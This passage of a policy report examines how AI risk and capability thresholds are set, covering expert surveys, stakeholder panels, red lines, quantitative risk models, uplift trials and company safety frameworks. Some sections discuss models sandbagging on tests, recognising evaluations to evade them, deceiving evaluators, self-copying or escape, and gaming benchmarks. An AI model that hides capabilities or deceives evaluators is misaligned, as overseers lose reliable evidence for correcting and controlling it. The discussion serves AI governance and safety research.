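|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models with openly available weights | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
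| The limits of current model tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Only about one in five respondents came from the private sector, so each of these gaps is uncertain by about half a point either way. With 98 statements to compare, a few large gaps would also appear by chance. The pattern is still plausible, because companies have more to lose from reporting duties than academics do, and their staff may put more trust in tests they help to write. A panel with more industry members would probably have reached different conclusions about compute and open models.

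### A "public" of 45

The public consultation ran on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could log in and answer six open questions. Two analysts coded the answers by topic and counted how many people made each point. Three analysts then read the written comments from both the survey and the consultation. They kept only the comments that at least two of them thought relevant to a theme, and grouped these into categories.

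The mean scores come entirely from the experts, and no formula gives the public's answers any weight, so combining the two groups meant reading their comments together. Reading them together is useful for finding objections that the survey's designers hadn't thought of, but it can't show how far the two groups agree, because they answered different questions.

Only 45 people took part in the consultation, and many were not typical members of the public. They recommended 79 publications and other resources on thresholds, most often *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett co-wrote. The first of the six questions asked which publications they found useful, which may have deterred people who had read none. One participant used the apparent pseudonym "Herp Derpingson". Schuett and colleagues report that three participants also took the expert survey, but four names appear in both of their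 published lists, including that of the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The true overlap could be larger, since only 54 of the experts agreed to be named.

The consultation added some ideas. Of the 45 participants, 26 argued that compute thresholds should only supplement other kinds, while three thought compute was enough on its own. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on how many people use a system or where they use it, which a test of the model alone would miss. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, though one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twelve people mentioned expert assessment as a way to choose limits, and eight mentioned public consultation. These counts show which ideas came up but don't measure how popular they are in any country.

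Analysts have the final say in a study like this, because they write the statements, choose the themes and decide which comments matter. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge several of the resulting problems. They never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they are, and four participants thought its fixed answers couldn't capture diverse views. They call their findings suggestive rather than authoritative. It would be a more serious failure if a government later cited the study as evidence that experts and the public had both been heard.

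### Negotiating in one room

The survey's experts preferred a third approach, in which governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected set thresholds together on a panel. People who meet face to face can explain their reasons and trade concessions. For example, a company might accept a stricter limit in return for a clear rule about which tests count.

No such panel has yet set a binding limit on frontier AI. The nearest examples are workshops such as those the Berkeley group held on its list of harms, where participants advise and the organisers write the result. Jackson and colleagues held a similar workshop in 2026 with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They combined what they heard with their own later analysis, and aimed to list open questions rather than answer them. They also concluded that some questions, such as who should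 build and check a risk model, can't be cleanly divided into technical and political ones, which is a reason to include both kinds of people on a panel.

In a workshop, the person who writes the report decides its final content. On a panel with real power, the voting rules and the allocation of seats would largely decide the outcome. Suppose five members propose yearly limits on the chance of a catastrophe of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and zero. If they vote on the limits two at a time, and everyone prefers the limit closest to their own, 1 in 10,000 will beat all the others. If two more members join who agree with the loosest proposal, the winner becomes 1 in 1,000, which is ten times looser, even though nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence.

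If a panel must agree unanimously before a limit takes effect, any member who is content with no limit can block it. If unanimity is instead required before a company releases a model, the most cautious member decides whether the release goes ahead. Panels that want to avoid deadlock may settle on words such as "severe" or "adequate", which each side can interpret as it likes.

Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. The survey's experts wanted their input but worried about their conflicts of interest. One solution would be to let companies give evidence and answer questions but not vote. Other members have weaknesses too. A charity with two staff can't attend as many meetings as a company with a policy department, and members who claim to represent the public may never have asked people what they think.

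### Experts draft and others endorse

The quickest method is to write a limit and collect support for it. In March 2024 scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of red lines. Schuett and colleagues reproduce five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
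- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

Asking people to endorse a written list suits red lines better than risk thresholds, because people can support a ban without understanding small probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable instead of something to manage. But much of the wording that supporters endorse is open to interpretation. For example, two people could sign the same list but disagree about whether a model that saves a weapons-maker a week of reading has helped "substantially".

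Campaigners also seek support from politicians and voters. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, says on its Australian campaign page that its volunteers' emails and a question at a town hall prompted five politicians to sign the Superintelligence Statement. The statement, drafted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

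Polls can play the same role. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) put proposals to 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Few people would object to an off switch if they didn't have to consider how a developer would guarantee one or what it would cost.

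When a red line is published as a statement for people to sign, the drafters decide where the line goes. Others can sign or decline, but they can't move the line, and those who decline usually aren't counted. The signatures therefore show that some people will publicly support a limit, but not how many would prefer a looser or stricter one. The drafters could learn more by testing several versions of the line on a random sample of the public before publishing any of them.

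### Who should have the last word

At present, AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance. The assessors found no evidence that OpenAI had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable, or had justified any departure from the norms in other industries. Some governments have no one able to object. In Australia, according to The Strategist, existing regulators are best placed to handle AI in medical devices and aircraft, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. The experts in the GovAI–OECD survey gave thresholds set by companies alone their lowest score.

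The experts preferred that stakeholder panels set thresholds, but they also wanted government authorities to be able to enforce them (1.46). A panel can't fine a company or block a release, so a government would have to adopt the panel's limit, and could also change it. The final decision will therefore rest with a legislature or regulator under almost any workable scheme. This is compatible with the experts' mild opposition to governments setting thresholds alone (−0.42), since a government can consult everyone else before deciding.

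There are good reasons to let governments decide. Voters can remove a government, but they have no hold over an expert panel or a company's board. A government can also weigh the risks of AI against its benefits to people who don't attend workshops. The main objection is that governments want the tax revenue and military advantages that AI may bring, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may accept more risk than its citizens would.

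One safeguard would be to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A regulator could lower the permitted risk on its own authority, but raise it only if experts judged the evidence sound and the public, through a representative survey or citizen panel, accepted the higher figure. The Superintelligence Statement similarly would lift its ban only if both groups agreed. The drawback is that the more cautious group always prevails, so unfounded public fear or excessive expert pessimism could delay a useful medicine for years. Such delays seem acceptable for preventing irreversible harms, such as extinction, but not for preventing harms that a company can correct after release. For correctable harms, a regulator should be free to adjust the limit in both directions as evidence comes in.

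No national arrangement gives a say to everyone at risk. An American or Chinese regulator would answer to its own country's citizens, while a model that helped start a pandemic would endanger people everywhere, including those in countries with no AI company to regulate.

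## Turning an accepted level of risk into a test for an AI model

A government that has decided how much harm it will accept from AI still can't check a model directly against that limit. Evaluators can give a model problems to solve, try to make it misbehave and watch people work with it, but these tests don't measure how many deaths it would cause. To work out which test result corresponds to the limit, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much the safeguards would help.

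### From harm to capability

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They connect the two with risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. A regulator or company can then look for the capability level at which the estimated harm would exceed the risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios, since nobody can list every path to harm for a technology with so many uses.

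*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from deliberate attacks by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success. It does this for a world without AI and again for a world with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack ten times a year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and a success kills 10,000 people. These invented numbers give 100 expected deaths a year, or one successful attack a century on average. If society will accept 100 more expected deaths a year because of AI, and AI affects only the chance of success, that chance can rise to at most 0.2%. An evaluator can then test a model's capability by asking whether it doubles an attacker's chance of success.

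The answer depends heavily on the chance of success without AI. Only that chance changes in the table; the ten attempts, the 10,000 deaths and the 100 extra deaths stay the same.

| Chance of success without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | Increase in the chance that adds 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 times |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.1 times |

Specialists could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how likely an attack is to succeed when hardly anyone has tried it. They would then disagree about whether a model that triples that chance is well within the limit or far beyond it. For a related reason, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to state the added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

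The doubling also holds only if AI changes nothing else. If a model raised the chance of success by half and also led more people to try, so that attempts rose from 10 to 15, expected deaths would rise by 125 to 225. A test that measured only the chance of success would still have put the model well inside the limit.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a yearly limit would suit companies' planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop. An assessor who counted only the harm in the 12 months after a model's release could miss most of it.

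Given this uncertainty, a company could estimate the risk again before each release, or it could work out in advance how risk relates to capability and then test only for capability. Koessler and colleagues prefer the second approach. It doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the capability threshold is only as good as the risk model behind it, but it lets people argue about the risk model before there is a finished product to sell.

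They also see a benefit in measuring several dangers in the same unit. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each danger might tolerate far more expected harm from cyber attacks than from biological weapons without realising it. Deriving both capability thresholds from the same risk threshold would reveal the difference.

Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to doubt the estimates. This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it gives a company that wants to release a model two excuses. Their other suggestions are harder to abuse. A company that exceeds a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to have more tests done, possibly by outsiders.

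### Filling in real numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller method in six steps. Researchers choose a scenario, break it into factors such as the number of attackers and the damage from each success, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick measures of AI's usefulness, such as test scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each factor. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

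*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Consulting experts about every factor is slow, so the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack.

Anterola and colleagues assumed that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year, within an estimated range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

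The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs behind the $68 billion estimate were their own guesses. They also left out any help that AI gives to defenders. Their conclusion that unrestricted access exceeds $1 billion is more reliable than the $68 billion estimate, because it holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

The $1 billion limit is less well supported than the $68 billion estimate of harm it is compared with. Anterola and colleagues took the limit from a Californian law that defines a catastrophe by the damage from a single incident, whereas their estimate adds up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. They therefore have no evidence that the public would set the limit at $1 billion a year.

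They declined to propose a number for biological weapons because there was too little evidence. Instead, they listed the stages of an attack and what researchers would need to measure at each. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, but an attacker also faces physical and practical obstacles. When every stage is necessary, a model that helps a lot with one may hardly change the overall chance of success if another stays almost impossible.

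Other researchers would represent the links between events more explicitly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how the chance of each event depends on the events leading to it. A network can include defences as well as attacks, and researchers can update it when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues compared the two methods and found no agreement on which to use. Networks handle feedback poorly, such as attackers changing tactics in response to a new defence, and both methods need numbers that experts struggle to supply. Most current models assume that their factors are independent. This is seldom justified, but without that assumption, somebody would have to estimate the connections between 45 pairs of factors in a model with ten factors.

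Automated AI research has no single path to harm, because faster progress could worsen many dangers at once. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing its normal trend and acting when a model breaks that trend. This kind of threshold doesn't require a forecast of deaths, but it doesn't show how much risk a given acceleration brings.

### Matching safeguards to capability

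A capability threshold shows when a developer must act, but not how much it must do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links the required safeguards to the level of danger. It starts with a risk tolerance, which Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set democratically, and then defines pairs of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator tracks danger, usually through a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get round them. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level.

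Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards therefore determine the third. In the invented example, suppose the safeguards stop some attackers from getting any help from the model, while the rest get its full benefit.

| Effect of the model on the chance of success | Extra deaths a year without safeguards | Share of attackers to stop, for 100 extra deaths | Share to stop, for 50 extra deaths |
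|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100 | None | 50% |
| 3 times | 200 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 times | 500 | 80% | 90% |
| 11 times | 1,000 | 90% | 95% |

Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. They observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers may have to limit a model's capabilities instead. They also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when a delay is less burdensome.

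They describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer could divide among different dangers. A developer that wanted its model to excel at programming might allocate more of the budget to cyber risk and less to other risks. American regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, as Koessler and colleagues recount. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now run a higher risk from debris if the other two were low. *CENTRY* (2026) instead sets a separate limit on the risk from each component of an AI system.

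The budget works only if its total is sensible. Purely as an illustration, Campos and colleagues use a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, there would be a 65% chance of at least one such attack within ten years, which few voters would call tolerable. People can easily accept a yearly percentage that looks small if nobody converts it to a longer period.

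Raman and colleagues are more sceptical about safeguards, and think some thresholds should ignore them because users can often get around a model's restrictions with prompts or remove them by further training. In the table, that would mean reading only the second column. A threshold that ignores safeguards works like a red line. This seems right for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't control what happens to it. It is too strict for a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided that outsiders have tested the safeguards and the developer can withdraw access.

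What happens when a model reaches the limit also needs to be decided in advance. *Silent Revision* (2026) describes a developer whose "high" threshold once meant not releasing a model and now means releasing it with safeguards.

### How much margin to leave

Capability thresholds rest on uncertain estimates, so Raman and colleagues want them set well below the point of real danger. They argue that evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, that safeguards are unreliable, and that cheaper computing lets more people improve a model after its release. In the invented example, a regulator might set the threshold at 1.5 times the original chance of success instead of 2 times, which would limit the expected extra deaths to 50.

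Evaluators can run an uplift study to see whether a model crosses the risk threshold. Uplift is how much the model improves what people can do. To measure it, researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the results.

If such a study finds an average uplift of 1.4 times, with a plausible range reaching up to 2.3, the model passes a test based on the average, because 1.4 is below 1.5. It fails a test based on the upper bound, and would fail even without the margin, because 2.3 times the original chance means 130 extra deaths when the accepted number is 100. Using the average lets a model through when the best guess is that it is safe enough, whereas using the upper bound requires evidence that rules out too much danger.

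Raman and colleagues mention both rules without insisting on either. If the range overlaps the threshold, they want the developer to run a larger study, which might have to be very large. A range narrows with the square root of the number of participants, so halving its width takes four times as many. If the true uplift is 1.4, bringing the upper bound below 1.5 would take at least 50 times as many.

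Real trials are small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered, though Raman and colleagues describe a similar exercise that Meta ran before releasing Llama 3 in 2024. These trials also grade only written plans, and a plan that scores 1.4 times as well is not necessarily 1.4 times as likely to work.

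With so little data, the choice between the average and the upper bound will often decide the outcome. Anthropic in effect used the upper bound for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It switched on stricter protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

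Anterola and colleagues propose the opposite burden of proof for cyber attacks. Their lowest threshold requires stronger safeguards when a model's rate of completing a simulated break-in from start to finish is distinguishable from zero. They use the lower bound of the estimated range for that rate so that one lucky run can't trigger the rule, but with the statistical method they chose, a single success raises the lower bound above zero and triggers it. A model that failed all ten attempts would pass, although its true success rate could still be as high as about 30%.

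An upper bound is the better choice when a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody could reverse it. Adding a margin to it could count the same uncertainty twice, so the margin should cover only what the study's range leaves out, such as tools attackers may add later and the gap between a plan on paper and a real attack.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, suggests keeping the highest thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Its example is a recent Anthropic model. Anthropic judged the model to be below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons but still took protective measures against that danger. Warning levels would make such decisions more predictable and an error at any single line less serious.

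### The Berkeley recommendations

The Berkeley group turned these principles into recommended limits for all eight of its categories of harm.

| Category | A model reaches the limit if |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | It is substantially more useful than existing sources for informing, planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyber attacks | It can help to create new or highly sophisticated attacks, puts attackers ahead of defenders, or exposes new kinds of target |
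| Autonomy | It can copy itself or escape, do critical work on improving AI, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help to develop offensive autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud outpace existing techniques, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
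| Toxicity | It produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or abuses of human rights |
| Discrimination | It exceeds the industry's accepted limits on tests of fairness, and outcomes differ substantially between groups |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups destitute |

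The word "substantial" or "substantially" appears in five of the eight limits. Some limits also look too strict or too loose as written. Almost any model will produce something illegal if a user tries hard enough, so the first limit on toxicity could rule out nearly all of them. The limit on discrimination relies on standards that the industry accepts, although the group argues elsewhere that industry can't set risk tolerances alone.

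Raman and colleagues present the limits as a template to which regulators would add numbers. Some of the limits would trigger closer risk management rather than an immediate halt. The group also warns against treating every measurable improvement as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason not to look for small ones.

They go furthest with CBRN weapons, where they put numbers on "substantial". A model reaches the limit if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

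- raises the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's performance, if that is a gain of 10 points or more

The halfway rule provides the margin of safety. Anthropic at the time described its red line as a model that brings a non-expert up to expert level. Raman and colleagues wanted to stop well short of that, particularly for models that anyone can download. Their 25-point rule roughly matches what Anthropic then called its yellow line.

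How strict a 25-point limit is depends on how the stages of an attack combine. If an abstract attack has five stages, each with a 25% chance of success, the chance of getting through all five is about 0.1%. A model that lifts one stage to 50% reaches the Berkeley limit and doubles the overall chance, which is the increase that society accepted. But a model that lifts two stages to 49% each stays just under the limit at both and nearly quadruples the overall chance.

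The rule can also miss a large change at a very difficult stage. Raising the chance of success at that stage from 1% to 20% is a gain of only 19 points, but it makes the whole attack 20 times as likely to succeed. Raman and colleagues tell evaluators to consider how capabilities interact, but their numbers don't account for this. Limiting how many times more likely the whole attack becomes would be closer to the risk that people care about, though someone would have to estimate the chance of success at every stage.

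### What to compare a model with

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the model passes. Koessler and colleagues favour measuring the added risk where a danger already exists, as with cyber attacks, because a limit on total risk would hold a developer responsible for crimes that would have happened anyway. They leave open whether the baseline should include AI and, if so, whose AI.

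Ziosi and colleagues found that developers used several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. In its trials, Anthropic compared its model with the internet because that was the most easily accessible alternative. Raman and colleagues suggest that the baseline for a skilled attacker should also include textbooks and technical documents that are not freely online, since comparing a model only with web searches could make it seem more helpful than it is.

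A baseline that moves with each release lets danger build up unnoticed. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous model, every release stays below a limit of 1.5 times its predecessor. But the chance has about doubled after four releases and is about six times the original after ten. Evaluators who kept the original baseline would have stopped the third release. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual buildup the "boiling frog" problem, and Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope.

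Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies also compare their models with those they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Defenders of marginal risk reasonably point out that withholding a downloadable model protects hardly anyone if it only offers what is already cheaply available elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument, and recommends the heaviest scrutiny for downloadable models that surpass the best closed ones and light measures for those well behind. However, it concedes that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users can remove protections and add abilities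 later. The best models also keep improving, so a capability that calls for the strictest checks one year could get the lightest soon afterwards.

European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists. This works partly because a new railway line or signalling system generally replaces an old one, so the total risk can't grow. But a new AI model is added to those already in use, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

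Fixing the baseline at a particular date keeps it from drifting. OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2024 policy referred to the web as it was around 2023. But the conditions of that date become harder to recreate over time. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see, so researchers may have to recruit people and deny them AI during a trial.

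Regulators could use both kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline is better for judging whether society has exceeded its limit, while a current one helps to decide who should act. If ten existing models offer the same dangerous help, blocking the eleventh won't bring the risk back down.

### Words that evaluators can't measure

Many published thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues accept that this phrase identifies the right concern about biological weapons, but say it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a 20% improvement in the same trial is meaningful.

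Companies have trouble with their own wording too. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic admitting in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also said that its higher threshold, read literally, would already apply to many models, but that this reading missed the risks it had in mind and it would probably revise the text. The company may well be right about the risk, but a threshold doesn't bind a developer that can reinterpret it after the test.

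Raman and colleagues sensibly propose wording thresholds so that different evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict. To do this, a threshold has to specify who is tested, on what task, against what comparison group, and how large a difference is allowed. The example's limit might read: "People with no training in the field, using the model and the internet, succeed at the set task no more than 1.5 times as often as similar people using the internet alone." It would also have to state the size of the trial and whether the limit applies to the average or the upper bound.

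The wording of a threshold must also specify how much effort goes into the test. Anterola and colleagues cite tests by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in which models did up to 59% better at a simulated break-in when they had ten times the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt on a small budget might succeed on a larger one, so if the threshold doesn't set the budget, a developer can pass by choosing a small one.

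### When the test stops measuring the danger

A test is useful only if the model tries. A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide a dangerous ability and then use it after release. Researchers call hiding an ability this way sandbagging, and by early 2025 they had produced examples of models underperforming on purpose. Raman and colleagues treat sandbagging as an intolerable risk in its own right, because it could invalidate the tests for every other danger.

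Direct methods of detecting deception seemed too immature to rely on, so the group proposed an indirect test. Developers should regard a model as an intolerable risk if it can correctly identify whether it is in a test or in real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals match its developers' intentions. Guessing would give 50%. Evaluators should check repeatedly during training and stop scaling up the model if it reaches the limit.

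Raman and colleagues present the 60% figure as tentative, and it has problems. A model that guesses at random will get 60 or more out of 100 questions right about 3% of the time, so a short test will sometimes wrongly flag a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error, and a model capable of recognising tests might recognise this one, answer at random and pass with a score of about 50%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their stand-in measure can catch a model that is just becoming aware of tests, but it gives little assurance about one that has long been aware of them.

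A test can also become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular score, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If a developer loses sales when a model scores above 60% on a test of dangerous skills, the developer has a reason to train the model to fail those particular questions or to choose a test on which the model does badly. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about such gaming and about companies under-reporting their results.

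Tests can also become less useful as models improve, even without any cheating. Campos and colleagues illustrated their method with a hypothetical threshold of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, above which a developer would need stronger protection against theft of the model. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because its scores no longer distinguished between them. A 60% threshold would still have triggered the requirement for stronger protection, but the scores could no longer show how much stronger the safeguards needed to be for each new model.

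Anterola and colleagues look for tests that current models haven't mastered, that other researchers have repeated, and that are directly relevant to the harm. Campos and colleagues add signs from outside the laboratory, such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime, which a developer can't hide by training a model to do badly on a test. They also want independent experts to approve the tests and run their own. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge separate stages of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

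### A good threshold now or a better one later

Raman and colleagues argue that, despite these weak points, the aim should be "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a bias towards safety where evidence is scarce. A developer might reasonably prefer to wait until researchers can measure the risk properly, but evidence about catastrophes will stay scarce, and a limit set after the harm comes too late for its victims. Koessler and colleagues add that companies already decide how much risk to accept each time they release a model, without stating the amount. Those unstated decisions would continue while developers waited for a perfect threshold.

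There are still some reasons to wait before setting a threshold. A poor threshold can reassure people who ought to be worried or block a valuable model for no good reason, and people may keep using a number after the guess behind it no longer holds. Anterola and colleagues were right not to invent a figure for biological weapons just to fill a gap.

How much evidence a threshold needs depends on what it triggers. A rough threshold is worth having if reaching it leads to more testing or tighter security, because a mistake wastes some time and money. A threshold that means abandoning a model for good needs much stronger evidence. A regulator could therefore start with rough thresholds that trigger safeguards, require developers to run the trials that would improve those thresholds, and have each one lapse on a set date unless somebody has reviewed the evidence.

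## Red lines in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies wrote most of the thresholds that now apply to frontier models. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". Each company describes the capabilities that worry it and what it will do if a model acquires them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to act on their policies.

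### What the policies rule out

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google has "critical capability levels", and Newman and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the one for cyber attacks.

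| Developer | Threshold | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as its present ones |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A model can replace the scarce specialists needed to design a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
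| Anthropic, sabotage | Heavily relied-on AI could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or is dramatically speeding up progress | Security research, fuller logs, tests of model behaviour, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards before release |
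| OpenAI, Critical | A model "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Google, cyber attacks | A model can significantly help with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more | Mitigations and a response plan |

None of these thresholds includes a probability of harm. The few numbers in them, such as Google's factor of ten, describe capability. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, quantify the risk from its models, but the policy contains no figure to compare the results with. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", giving existential threats as an example, instead of adopting a legal definition.

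The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are not red lines in the strict sense, because a company can satisfy all of them with good enough safeguards. OpenAI's levels come closest to the intolerable thresholds that companies promised in Seoul, because OpenAI may not release a model that reaches one of its levels unless the model has safeguards.

Anthropic's thresholds are weaker. Its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but says it "cannot commit to following" this recommendation alone. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon match them has contained the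 risk and Anthropic has not. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to.

Chinese developers are harder to compare. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 framework by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI, but class it as an independent proposal. It doesn't commit Zhipu.ai or any other company to a limit.

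### How the policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment in which OpenAI scored 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance, covered all twelve policies. Six assessors at the non-profit SaferAI scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

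Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The assessors wanted companies to state a maximum probability and severity, but mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would still have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers risk tolerance, compared with 75% on governance. The assessors suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier risks are still being developed.

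The scores give credit for making a commitment, whatever its quality, and are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. Three of the six assessors, Campos, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects how far a policy departs from their own proposal. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a measurable limit.

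The same assessment found no sign of public consultation at OpenAI. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the assessment and gave outsiders a larger role, but they are all specialists. External reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. They comment on whether a Risk Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic was right to withhold parts of it. Anthropic decides whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the policy includes no step for consulting the public or a regulator on that decision.

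### Limits that moved

Companies can rewrite their policies at any time, and several limits have become looser or narrower. The reasons in the table are the ones the companies gave.

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
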